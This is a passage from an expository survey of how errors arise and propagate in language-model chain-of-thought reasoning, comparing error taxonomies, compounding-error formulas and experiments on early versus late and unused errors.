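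Mukherjee and colleagues reconstruct the graph after the model has finished, by having a language model pick out the premises of each step. *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that builds the graph during the reasoning. A search procedure picks two statements and a language model draws a conclusion from those two alone, so the premises of every step are known from the start. Annotators judged that about 82% of a sample of the system's steps followed from their premises, compared with 65% for a model that wrote the whole argument in one go.

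### Local, propagation and restoration errors

The usual names for errors in such a graph come from Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, who studied calculations and puzzles that a program can also solve step by step. For a step v, let s(v) be the correct value and ŝ(v) the value that the model wrote. If the model applied an operation f to the earlier values u₁, …, uₖ, then

- the value is right if ŝ(v) = s(v), and
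- the computation is right if f(u₁, …, uₖ) = ŝ(v).

The second test uses the values in the model's own text, so a step can pass it even if those values are wrong. The two tests give four labels:

- **Fully correct:** the step and everything it depends on have right values and right computations.
- **Local error:** the premises have right values, but the computation is wrong.
- **Propagation error:** the computation is right, but at least one premise has a wrong value.
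- **Restoration error:** the value is right, but the computation is wrong.

Suppose a model starts the pens problem with 14 × 6 = 86 and makes no other mistake.

| Step | Correct value | Premises | Computation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 6 = 86 | 84 | right | wrong | local error |
| 86 − 20 = 66 | 64 | 86 is wrong | right | propagation error |
| 66 ÷ 8 = 8.25 | 8 | 66 is wrong | right | propagation error |

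In logical terms, the first step is invalid, and the other two are valid but unsound. The numbers in the problem also count as points in the graph, so if the model misread 14 boxes as 41 and wrote 41 × 6 = 246, the multiplication would be a propagation error even though no earlier step was wrong.

Now suppose the model reaches 66 and then writes 66 ÷ 8 = 8. This is a restoration error: the value is right, but the calculation is wrong, because 66 ÷ 8 is 8.25. The model may have remembered the answer, or made a second slip that happened to cancel the first.

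### Steps that fit no label

The premises, inference and result of a step can each be right or wrong, and the table shows all eight combinations for the last step of the pens problem. "Inference" means the calculation as written. Premises count as right if their values are true, even if the step should have used different ones. The last column applies the grid-puzzle codes, where code 4 marks a premise taken from an earlier wrong conclusion.

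| Premises | Inference | Result | Example | Label of Dziri and colleagues | Code of Tyagi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 64 ÷ 8 = 8 | fully correct | RR |
| right | right | wrong | 84 ÷ 8 = 10.5 | none | RW-a |
| right | wrong | right | 84 ÷ 8 = 8 | local and restoration | RR |
| right | wrong | wrong | 64 ÷ 8 = 9 | local | RW-a |
| wrong | right | right | 66 ÷ 8 = 8 whole pens | propagation | WR-4 |
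| wrong | right | wrong | 66 ÷ 8 = 8.25 | propagation | WW-4b |
| wrong | wrong | right | 66 ÷ 8 = 8 | restoration | WR-4 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 66 ÷ 8 = 8.5 | none | WW-4a |

In the last row, the model inherits a wrong 66 and then divides it wrongly. This step fits none of the three error labels, because a local error requires correct premises, a propagation error requires a correct computation, and a restoration error requires a correct result. Dziri and colleagues present their four labels as covering every step, but they give no rule for this case. The omission matters more in long calculations, where more steps start from wrong values.

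The grid-puzzle code 4a does cover this case, since the "a" marks a new mistake on top of the inherited one. Mukherjee and colleagues also avoid the gap by using "native error" for any step with a fault of its own, whatever its premises, and "accumulation error" only for a step that reasons correctly from a wrong premise. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) has a single label for a wrong conclusion from false premises, so it would give 8.25 and 8.5 the same label.

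The grid-puzzle codes record whether the premise and the conclusion are right, but they describe the inference only when the conclusion is wrong. They therefore give both 66 ÷ 8 = 8 and the version with whole pens the code WR-4, although the model miscalculated in the first and correctly rounded down in the second. A reader who sees only "66 ÷ 8 = 8" may not be able to tell whether the model miscalculated or rounded down.

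The second row also has no label under the 2023 definitions. In 84 ÷ 8 = 10.5, both numbers and the division are correct, but the model has not subtracted the faulty pens. The mistake is in the graph, where the arrow comes from step 1 instead of step 2.

Even a step whose premise, calculation and result are all right can fall outside the four labels. Suppose the model reaches 8 by the restoration error and adds that two classes together get 16 pens. The second step is not fully correct, because it depends on an earlier computation that was wrong. It is not a propagation error either, because Dziri and colleagues require a wrong value for that label. Mukherjee and colleagues would call it an accumulation error, since for them a step inherits an error from any faulty step it relies on.

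### The error analysis in *Faith and Fate*

Dziri and colleagues used three tasks: long multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two that are next to each other. For each problem, a program produced the true graph, which in multiplication has a point for every one-digit product, sum and carry. The models wrote their working in a fixed format so that the researchers could compare it with the true graph value by value. They did this for GPT-4, which saw a few worked examples in the prompt, and for a version of GPT-3 they had trained on worked solutions.

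Dziri and colleagues sorted the steps by depth, which is the length of the longest path from the problem's own numbers to the step. In the pens problem, the 84 has depth 1, the £42 has depth 2 even though the model writes it last, and the 8 pens per class have depth 3. Nearly all steps at the shallowest depths were fully correct, but the share of fully correct steps fell sharply towards zero as depth increased. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors. They concluded that the models could carry out single steps but could not combine them correctly.

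The ratio of propagation errors to local errors is weak evidence for that conclusion. One local error can cause many propagation errors, as 86 caused two in the pens problem. Local errors also become rarer with depth, because by definition they need right premises. Suppose a model works through a single line of steps, miscalculates 5% of the time at each one, and never recovers from an error. At the second step, local and propagation errors are equally common. At the tenth, about 3% of chains have a local error and 35% a propagation error, although the model is no worse at calculating than it was at the first. The share of wrong computations among steps with right premises, measured at each depth, would be better evidence. If that share rose with depth, the models would be getting worse as the calculation went on.

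In the grid puzzles, each point in the true graph is a partly filled table, and the solver fills in the cells in one particular order. Any value missing from the true graph counts as wrong, so a model that filled in the cells correctly in another order would appear to make mistakes. The worked examples followed the solver's order, which probably kept this from happening often.

Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the list task. They were sometimes close to zero in multiplication, but correct answers there still did not always come from correct working. Among the correct answers to 4-digit by 2-digit multiplications, a size absent from the training examples, 82.3% had at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised answers, since whole products probably appear in training text more often than the intermediate steps.

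That explanation is uncertain, because there are 810,000 products of this size and ordinary text seems unlikely to contain most of them. The model may have worked out parts of the answer without using what it had written, or the errors may have been in digits that did not affect the total. The 82.3% also describes only the correct answers, which were probably few, because the trained GPT-3 failed on products larger than those in its training data. If so, restoration errors could appear in most correct answers and still be rare among all the steps.

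### What later work found

The 2023 results are dated, since they come from tests run between January and May of that year, when GPT-4 got 59% of 3-digit by 3-digit products right. Later studies have applied the same ideas to other models, but they often use the same terms to count different things.

*Limits of Deep Learning* (Zubić, Soldá and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to state-space models, which keep a fixed-size running summary of the text instead of looking back over all of it. In multiplication, propagation errors were two to four times as common as local errors. In one example, a model multiplying 9 by 63 correctly found that 9 × 3 = 27 but carried 3 instead of 2. It then added correctly but still got the middle digit of the answer wrong. The ratio has the same weakness as in the earlier study, since a single wrong carry can make several later values wrong.

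*Watch Your Steps* (2024) classed 77.8% of errors as local and 22.2% as non-local, which appears to show the opposite, but it counted at most one error per chain and so left out inherited errors. Models wrote their reasoning as calls to named functions, each with inputs and an output. The researchers marked the first clearly wrong output as a local error. If there was none, they classed the error as non-local, meaning the model had used a wrong sequence of steps, most often by copying a value from the wrong place. Such copying errors resemble 84 ÷ 8 = 10.5, the kind of step that the 2023 labels leave out. Chains with both kinds of error count as local, so 22.2% may be too low.

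Restoration errors have been harder to find in newer models. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for them in five models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered school and competition mathematics questions and physics questions. A language model flagged restoration errors in 0 to 2.1% of correct answers, depending on the model tested and the set of questions. These rates are not directly comparable with the 82.3%, which counts any error in the working of a much more detailed calculation.

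Arcuschin and colleagues also define "restoration error" differently, as a mistake that the model later corrects without mentioning it. In the pens problem, the model would make one by writing 14 × 6 = 86 and then 84 − 20 = 64. Under the 2023 definitions, the second step is a restoration error only if the reader takes 86 as its premise. If the reader takes the premise to be 84, the number the step actually uses, the step's computation is right.

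Some of the flagged cases are doubtful. In one, GPT-4o wrote y = 2 × y for the number of bananas in a basket and then used y = 2 × 70 = 140, which looks like a slip of notation. In another, Llama 3.3 made a remark about a dragon's reach that no later step used, so under the researchers' own rules it should have counted as an unused step. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the cases they found to memorised questions. That is plausible, but their direct evidence comes from Gemini 2.0 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could recall details of old competition problems but were not among the five models.

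### Whether an inherited error counts as a mistake

In the pens example, the model miscalculated once but wrote three false numbers. A grader who checks only the calculations would mark two of the three steps right, while one who checks the values would mark none right. Both scores are valid because they measure different things.

It makes sense to accept 86 − 20 = 66 when judging that step alone, because the subtraction is right and a training method that penalised it would discourage correct subtraction. Bostrom and colleagues' annotators judged steps this way, asking only whether each conclusion followed from its own premises. The same principle exists in numerical computing, where Panchekha's *Local Error and Blame Analysis* describes a test that blames an operation only if its output is inaccurate when its inputs are accurate.

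Panchekha's test differs slightly from checking the calculation as written. Applying it to a language model would mean replacing the 66 with 64 and asking the model to divide again. A model that wrote 66 ÷ 8 = 8.5 might well get 64 ÷ 8 right, because the division is easier. The step would then pass the test despite containing a miscalculation, one partly caused by the wrong premise.

Someone who wants to rely on the chain needs a stricter standard, because 66 and 8.25 are both false however the model reached them. Many benchmarks mark only the first error and leave the later steps unlabelled. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) labels the later steps too, in 3,872 chains of reasoning about sound recordings. A step counts as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, for example to rule out an answer, but as correct if it only restates or organises what came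 before. Under this rule, 86 − 20 = 66 is wrong, but a sentence repeating that there were 86 pens could pass, although it is also false.

Where possible, Zhao and colleagues give a step that inherits an error the same label as the original error. If a model wrongly reports the sound of a dog and later picks an answer because of it, they label both steps as errors about whether a sound exists. This keeps the cause visible, but the totals then combine original and inherited errors. Errors about whether a sound exists make up 32.3% of the wrong steps, and reasoning errors make up 8.6%. The first kind tends to occur early, so one false sound can add several steps to its category, while a reasoning error near the end has few later steps to affect. The percentages therefore do not show how often models made each kind of mistake in the first place.

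The number of separate mistakes is more informative for judging the model, and the pens example has only one. But the last step still counts against the model, unlike the subtraction. Nothing about 66 pens looks wrong, whereas a class cannot receive 8.25 pens, and a careful solver would have gone back to check. Both steps are propagation errors, so you can't tell from the label that the model missed an obvious sign of a mistake in the last one.

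## How an early error affects later steps

In the pens problem, one wrong calculation (14 × 6 = 86) made both later results wrong. Real chains can have dozens of steps, and the effect of an error depends on the length of the chain and where the error occurs. An error can lead to wrong steps and wrong answers, and the number of one can rise while the number of the other stays the same.

### The chance of a chain with no errors

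If each step is right with probability p, regardless of what came before, a chain of n steps has no errors with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

This formula assumes that an error does not change the risk of error in later steps, and that all steps and all problems are equally hard. If the success rate per step is 100% on half the problems and 98% on the other half, the average is still 99%, but 77% of 30-step chains have no errors instead of the 74% the formula gives. pⁿ predicts the share of right answers only if every error makes the answer wrong.

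*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version for multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. If pₖ is the chance that step k is right when all earlier steps are right, the chance of a flawless chain is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, even if the steps are not independent. If each pₖ is at least 1 − ε, the product is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly 1 − nε when nε is small. In this formula, longer chains fail more often only because they have more steps that can go wrong. The formula does not amplify errors, although the paper describes the chain as an error amplifier.

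A system can reduce this risk by checking each result and trying again if the check fails. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculate how much this helps. Suppose the system allows R attempts per step. As long as the earlier results are right, the check rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and an accepted result is wrong with probability at most α. The chance of completing N steps with every result right is then at least

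[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ

More attempts bring the first factor closer to 1 but leave the second unchanged. A system can guarantee 95% reliability over 100 steps only if no more than about 1 in 1,950 accepted results is wrong, however many times it retries.

### Errors that make later errors likelier

Liu and colleagues also give a simple model in which earlier errors raise the risk of later ones. Let q be the chance that a step is wrong when all earlier steps are right, and qₜ the chance that step t is wrong, averaged over all chains. The constant c measures how much an earlier error adds to the risk:

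qₜ = q + c(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₜ₋₁)

The equation for the next step has one extra term, cqₜ. Subtracting one equation from the other gives qₜ₊₁ − qₜ = cqₜ, so the error rate grows by a factor of 1 + c at every step. Since q₁ = q, it follows that

qₜ = q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, each earlier error adds five percentage points to the error rate of every later step. The table compares a 30-step chain under these values with one in which errors don't affect later steps.

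| | c = 0 | c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate at step 30 | 1% | 4.1% |
| Expected number of wrong steps | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Chance of a flawless chain | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Expected wrong steps in chains with at least one | 1.15 | 2.55 |

The expected number of wrong steps more than doubles, but the chance of a flawless chain stays at 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, because c has no effect until the first error. Before then, each step still has a 1% risk of error, so the extra errors all occur in chains that already contain one.

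If any error ruins the answer, c makes no difference to accuracy. It matters when a model can recover from one mistake but not from several, or when someone wants to use the intermediate results. Early errors also lead to more later errors. In the example, an error at step 1 leads to 3.1 further errors on average, compared with 0.3 for an error at step 25.

Liu and colleagues present the formula as a rough approximation and do not fit it to data. Their experiments could not test it, because they scored whole answers rather than the steps within a chain. The formula also fails in long chains, because with the values above, the error rate passes 100% at step 96. It treats every earlier error as equally harmful to every later step, even to steps that do not use the wrong result, and it does not separate propagated errors from new mistakes.

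### How strongly steps pass errors on

Some steps shrink an error and others enlarge it. In the pens problem, 86 is 2 too high. Subtracting 20 leaves the error at 2, and dividing by 8 reduces it to 0.25. If the last step had multiplied by 8 instead, the error would have grown to 16.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*. Training usually teaches a model to predict each step from correct earlier steps, but in use the model builds on its own output. They derive a limit on how much this difference can worsen the model's final step.

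They treat the output of each step as a list of numbers. Let J(i, t) be the matrix that describes how a small change in step i affects step t directly. Its spectral norm, ‖J(i, t)‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch such a change. An error can travel from step i to the last step, T, along many paths, so they multiply the norms along each path and add up the results:

ρ(i, T) = ‖J(i, T)‖ + Σ ‖J(k, T)‖ × ρ(i, k), summed over the steps k between i and T

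The main part of the limit is C × Σ ρ(t, T) × εₜ, summed over all steps before the last. Here εₜ is the largest error the model makes at step t when the earlier steps are correct, and C depends on the method used to score the final output. Another term covers errors too large for the small-change approximation.

Suppose that every norm equals a. If each step uses only the one before it, an error's effect after m steps is at most aᵐ times its original size, so it fades when a is below 1. If each step uses all the earlier ones, the limit is a(1 + a)ᵐ⁻¹ times the original size, which grows with m even when a is small. With a = 0.2, an error 20 steps before the end could grow to 6.4 times its original size. The formula of Liu and colleagues shows the same kind of growth, because there too every earlier error feeds into every later step.

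Li and colleagues tested the limit on three small models, Qwen-1.5B, Llama-1B and Gemma-2B, after training them on graph problems such as finding shortest paths. The graphs had ten points, and the chains had up to six steps. The limit and the actual loss from building on the model's own steps both rose as the chains got longer. The limit was about 8 times the actual loss for Qwen, but between 100,000 and a million times the actual loss for the other two models. The limit may therefore help researchers compare training methods, but they cannot use it to predict how many answers will be wrong. Six steps are also too few to show that errors keep growing exponentially.

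A training method designed to reduce the norms improved average test accuracy by 3.5% across seven tasks, and by 8.2% on longer inputs. The method also shortened the chains of thought, so lower amplification may not explain the whole improvement.

### The case that early errors do most damage

Early errors seem likely to do the most damage, since more steps can build on them. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, using reasoning models on competition mathematics. They counted everything before a model's first "Alternatively" as its first step, so a "step" can be a complete attempt at the problem.

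Researchers stopped a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 after its first reasoning step and asked for an answer. When that early answer was wrong, the final answer the model gave after reasoning without interruption was 40% less accurate on average. The pattern held for both easier and harder questions, and also for Qwen3-8B. But a model that has made no mistake can still give a wrong early answer because it has not finished working. Differences in difficulty within each group of questions may also explain some of the gap.

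In a more direct test, Liao and colleagues inserted an error. They took the explanation a model had written at the end of a correct solution, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. In one version, wherever the correct answer still appeared in the text, they changed it by 1 or 10. The DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 94.8% with the unaltered text to 28.5% with the altered text, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

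This shows that a wrong result near the beginning of a trace can do great harm. But the altered text, though placed early in the trace, came from the end of a finished solution. The model was therefore given what looked like an almost complete solution with a wrong result, which may be more persuasive than a mistake in the first line of working.

Their third test used errors that a model had made itself. They collected 53 questions, each with a wrong first step from the DeepSeek model, and kept only steps from which neither that model nor a larger one had recovered. Eight models then continued from these steps. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points compared with starting from the question alone, and Qwen3-235B-A22B lost nothing. These losses are much smaller than those from the planted errors, but the questions were so hard that even the best model solved only 47.2%, and many models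 would have failed them even without the wrong first step. Liao and colleagues altered only the first step in these tests, so the results cannot show whether the same error would have been less harmful later.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied where naturally occurring errors begin. They split reasoning traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into segments and had Gemini 3 Pro mark those that introduced an error preventing the right answer. People checked some of its labels. More than 85% of the changes from a valid to an invalid segment occurred in the first 30% of a trace.

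Measuring an error's position as a fraction of the trace's length exaggerates how early the errors are, because traces that end in a wrong answer tend to continue long after the error. If a model goes wrong at segment 20 of a solution that should take 40, the error is halfway through, but if the model continues to segment 100, the same error falls in the first 20%. The labels also leave out errors that the model recovered from. The result therefore describes where the errors that led to wrong answers start, but not how likely an error at each position is to lead to one.

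Zhu and colleagues also generated several new continuations from the last valid segment before each failure. In just over 20% of failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. In the rest, none did, even with the error removed. Many of those problems may have been too hard for the model, in which case the early error was a sign of the difficulty rather than the cause of the failure.

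### The case that late errors do most damage

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found the opposite pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They inserted one error into each correct solution and had Qwen2.5-7B continue from there. A numeric error changed a number slightly, and a symbolic error replaced an operation with its opposite, such as plus with minus. The table lists their main results by how many steps of the original solution remained after the error.

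| Steps remaining | Position of error | Type | Accuracy without error | Accuracy with error | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | step 2 of 4 | numeric | 95.75% | 81.11% | 14.64 |
| 1 | step 3 of 4 | numeric | 95.75% | 66.19% | 29.56 |
| 1 | step 2 of 3 | symbolic | 96.19% | 78.28% | 17.91 |
| 0 | step 4 of 4 | numeric | 95.75% | 44.06% | 51.69 |
| 0 | step 3 of 3 | symbolic | 96.19% | 39.41% | 56.78 |
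| 0 | step 2 of 2 | symbolic | 98.85% | 54.88% | 43.97 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models become more committed to a line of reasoning as they approach the answer. A simpler explanation is that a late error leaves the model fewer steps in which to correct it. In one of their examples, a baker has 90 cookies left and bakes 30 more, and the inserted error gives the total as 115. This total is the final answer, so the model can only get the problem right by contradicting what it has just written.

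The symbolic errors at step 2 support this explanation. They caused a drop of 43.97 points when step 2 was the last step, but only 17.91 points when one more step followed. Distance from the beginning cannot explain this difference, because the errors were at the same step in both cases.

The paper's appendix, however, gives different results for numeric errors than the main table, with nearly equal drops of 59.92, 60.47 and 61.70 points at steps 2, 3 and 4. This disagreement, which the paper does not explain, weakens the evidence that late numeric errors are worse. For symbolic errors, the appendix still shows larger drops at later steps, from 69.67 points at step 2 of 2 to 80.80 at step 4 of 4. The paper reports no results for errors at step 1, which should have the most later steps to affect.

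### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict arises because the researchers mean different things by "early" and "late". Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to the grade-school problems averaged about 300 tokens, while the wrong first steps that Liao and colleagues collected averaged 1,355, so a whole four-step solution would usually fit inside one of those first steps. An error at "step 4 of 4" in one experiment could therefore count as a first-step error in the other.

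Room for repair explains the order of the results in the grade-school table, but a model also has to notice that something is wrong. After the altered first step, Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 more tokens and still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time. The DeepSeek model did little extra work, writing about 1,120 tokens compared with 946 after the correct version.

Natural errors are also more likely on problems that the model finds hard, whereas inserted errors can appear in easy ones. The model may therefore repeat a natural error if it starts over. This could explain why removing natural errors corrected only about a fifth of the failures that Zhu and colleagues studied, and why natural wrong openings did so little harm compared with starting afresh. But the inserted and natural errors came with different questions and first steps, so we can't attribute the gap between their effects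 to problem difficulty alone.

The best-supported conclusion is that an error shortly before the answer is dangerous in a short chain, because the model has few steps left to correct it. In long traces, most errors that lead to a wrong answer may well begin early, but these experiments do not show that an early error is more likely to do so than a later one. To settle that, researchers would have to insert the same error at different points in long traces and vary how much the model can write afterwards.

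### Missing facts and later steps in recent models

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 967 four-step questions. One question asks for a political party from the country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. The model has to identify Bernard Shaw and then Ireland, calculate that a group of 7 people can form 35 committees of 3, and find the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, which is Fine Gael. The models chose from four options and also answered each step as a separate question.

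When a model got all four smaller questions right, it still answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without written reasoning, compared with about 82% with it, a gain of 21.9 percentage points. The gain shrank as the number of wrong smaller answers rose, and with three wrong, written reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Written reasoning therefore helped models combine facts they knew, but did little when most of the facts were missing. The smaller questions were asked separately, so the wrong answers show what a model tends to get wrong, but not necessarily which errors it made in its chain of thought.

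The results also allow a rough check of the product model. For each language model, the table compares accuracy on the full questions with the product of its accuracies on the four smaller questions, which is the expected share of flawless chains if errors at different steps were independent.

| Model | Written reasoning | Product of step accuracies | Full questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | no | 41.7% | 49.2% |
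| GPT-5.4 | yes | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 67.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | no | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | yes | 65.4% | 72.6% |

The product is a little too low in every case. Models can guess the right option after a mistake, which raises their scores. Their errors may also cluster on the same hard questions, which would leave more questions free of errors than the product implies.

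Accuracy was lowest at the fourth and last step, mostly because that step is harder and only partly because models carried over earlier errors. Gu and colleagues compared two versions of the test, one in which models received the correct answers to earlier steps and one in which they had to use their own. Without written reasoning, the average error rate at step 4 was 28.3% when models received the correct answers and 33.0% when they used their own, so inherited errors added 4.7 percentage points.

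### Whether mistakes cause new mistakes

A model that has made one error may be more likely to make another in the same chain. This may be because it reasons correctly from a wrong value, because the wrong text disrupts its later reasoning, or because the problem is hard throughout. The comparison by Gu and colleagues uses the same questions in both versions, which removes differences in difficulty, but the extra errors can still include both inherited mistakes and new ones.

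Counting errors in failed traces also does not show whether one error leads to another. Zhu and colleagues found that 43.5% of the traces they analyzed had exactly one invalid segment, so traces with several were common. Early errors may have caused later ones, but the same pattern could arise if some problems were much harder than others.

A better test is to change the model's history while keeping the next task the same. Liu and colleagues report that Sinha and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by putting errors in the models' histories. These errors could make later reasoning worse, although the effect was weaker when models thought before answering. This is evidence that c can be above zero, but it does not establish that the effect is constant or adds up as the formula assumes.

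### Errors passed between agents

Errors can also spread between models that work together as agents and use each other's messages. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran teams of Qwen models with and without an inserted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. They combined these measurements along the paths between agents to predict the change in the final output, much as the amplification limit combines the effects of individual steps. Across six ways of organising a team, including sequences, voting and debate, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the final effect directly. These correlations measure how well each method predicted the size of the change in content, not whether the answer would be wrong. Giving retrieved documents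 to the agents their method picked out raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over using no documents, with 16% more tokens. That comparison does not separate the benefit of choosing the right agents from the benefit of the documents.

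## Wrong premises that do not change the answer

Suppose a model starts the pens problem with 14 × 6 = 86, although the school has 84 pens. Whether the final answer is wrong depends on what the model does with the 86.

| Outcome | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | "Wait, 14 × 6 is 84", then 84 − 20 = 64 and 64 ÷ 8 = 8 | 8, right |
| Abandoned | A fresh start: 14 ÷ 8 = 1.75 boxes per class, or 10.5 pens, less 2.5 faulty ones | 8, right |
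| Used, answer right | 66 ÷ 8 = 8.25, rounded down to whole pens | 8, right |
| Used, answer wrong | 66 ÷ 8 = 8.25 | 8.25, wrong |

Grading the final answer detects only the last case, so a reader has to trace the 86 through the rest of the text to find the others.

### Following an error through a trace

Lee and colleagues did this on a large scale with ReasoningFlow, their map of which statements in a trace depend on which others. They collected 1,260 traces from five open-weight models: three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two non-reasoning models (Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3). Each model answered 30 competition math problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 24 debate questions, such as whether to prohibit flag burning.

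The map has eight labels for the units of a trace: restatement, reasoning, fact, assumption, planning, example, reflection (a comment such as "this seems off") and conclusion, which covers provisional answers and the final one. Fourteen kinds of arrow connect the units.

| Purpose | Arrows | What they connect |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving content | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | a premise to its result, a plan to the step that carries it out, a statement to its repetition, a fact to its details, an idea to an example |
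| Planning | proceed, decompose, verify, backtrack | a step to the next plan, a plan to its parts, a result to a plan to check it, a plan to its alternative |
| Commenting | positive, negative, uncertain | a statement to a comment on it |
| Comparing | support, attack | a statement to a later one that agrees with it or contradicts it |

Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces by hand, with two people working separately on each. They agreed closely on the arrows (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92). Gemini models then labelled the full set, but less reliably. The best model's arrows had an F1 of only 0.65 against the hand-labelled traces. The score rose to 0.87 when a person corrected 30 of the automatic maps. However, people tend to accept existing labels, and Lee and colleagues expect less agreement with maps drawn from scratch.

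A Gemini model also judged whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was correct, using only the units up to two arrows back. The researchers checked 153 of the errors it reported and judged 61% to be clear errors, 19% partial errors and 20% not errors. An error counts as used if a path of arrows leads from it to a conclusion, and as unused otherwise. A used error can be followed by a right or a wrong final answer.

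| Model | Subject | Wrong steps | Unused | Used, answer right | Used, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | mathematics | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | mathematics | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-oss-120B | mathematics | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| QwQ-32B | science | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | science | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | science | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
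| Qwen2.5-32B | mathematics | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | mathematics | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | science | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | science | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

For the reasoning models, the paper's overall figures are 79.6% of errors unused, 6.0% leading to a right answer and 14.4% leading to a wrong one. These match a plain average of the first six rows, which gives GPT-oss's 61 errors in mathematics as much weight as QwQ's 3,398 in science. When all 8,134 errors are pooled, 82.8% are unused, 6.0% lead to a right answer and 11.2% lead to a wrong one.

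The models without reasoning training mostly used their errors, as expected from chains that run in one direction. The exception is DeepSeek-V3 in mathematics, which has the highest unused share in the table. The paper's discussion describes both models as having low unused rates in mathematics, which contradicts the table for DeepSeek-V3. With only 30 problems, one or two very long traces could account for DeepSeek-V3's high share. The science questions are multiple choice, which makes it easier to reach the right answer from a wrong premise and may explain why Qwen2.5's share of used errors with a right answer is so much higher in science.

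The table does not show how often a trace with errors reaches the right answer, because a trace can contain an unused error and still get the answer wrong for another reason. Pham and colleagues counted whole traces in their study of faithfulness to a supplied text. They found that 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step reached the right answer, though their test set consists of traces on which judges had disagreed.

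### Corrected or abandoned

The unused category includes both errors that the model corrected and errors that it dropped. Lee and colleagues read 30 unused errors from the reasoning models. The model had switched to a different strategy in 12 cases, corrected the step in 10 and rejected the assumption behind it in three. Two errors were irrelevant facts, and in the remaining three the automatic map had missed an arrow, so those errors had in fact been used. If this small sample is typical, models corrected about a third of their unused errors and dropped about half when they abandoned a strategy or an assumption.

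Missing arrows matter because a single gap can make a used error look unused. To test how much the results depend on the labelling model, the researchers had GPT-5.1 relabel DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces. The share of errors that went unused hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share leading to a right answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share leading to a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The finding that most errors go unused is therefore much firmer than the split between errors that lead to right answers and errors that lead to wrong ones.

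Many corrections happen in the middle of the reasoning, within a few steps of the error. When a model explicitly contradicted an earlier step, the original statement was correct 64% of the time and the replacement 84% of the time. The replacements also contributed to a correct final answer more often (20%, compared with 5% for the originals).

The 64% is oddly high for statements that the model later rejected. If each replacement replaces one original, both statements must have been judged correct in at least 48% of the pairs, but two contradictory statements cannot both be correct. Some "corrections" may only have made a statement more precise, or the judge may have missed errors. The rise from 64% to 84% suggests that these checks help, but it does not measure how many errors they remove.

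The models' comments on their own steps were also an informative but unreliable sign of whether those steps were correct. In the reasoning models, 78.1% of the steps they approved of were correct, compared with 66.2% of those they expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% of those they disapproved of.

### Which errors are easiest to repair

Models naturally make different kinds of errors on different problems, so it is hard to compare how well they repair each kind. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore inserted errors into correct solutions to school word problems. They changed a number by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They checked by hand that each error would change the answer if the model did not correct it.

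They compared three kinds of error:

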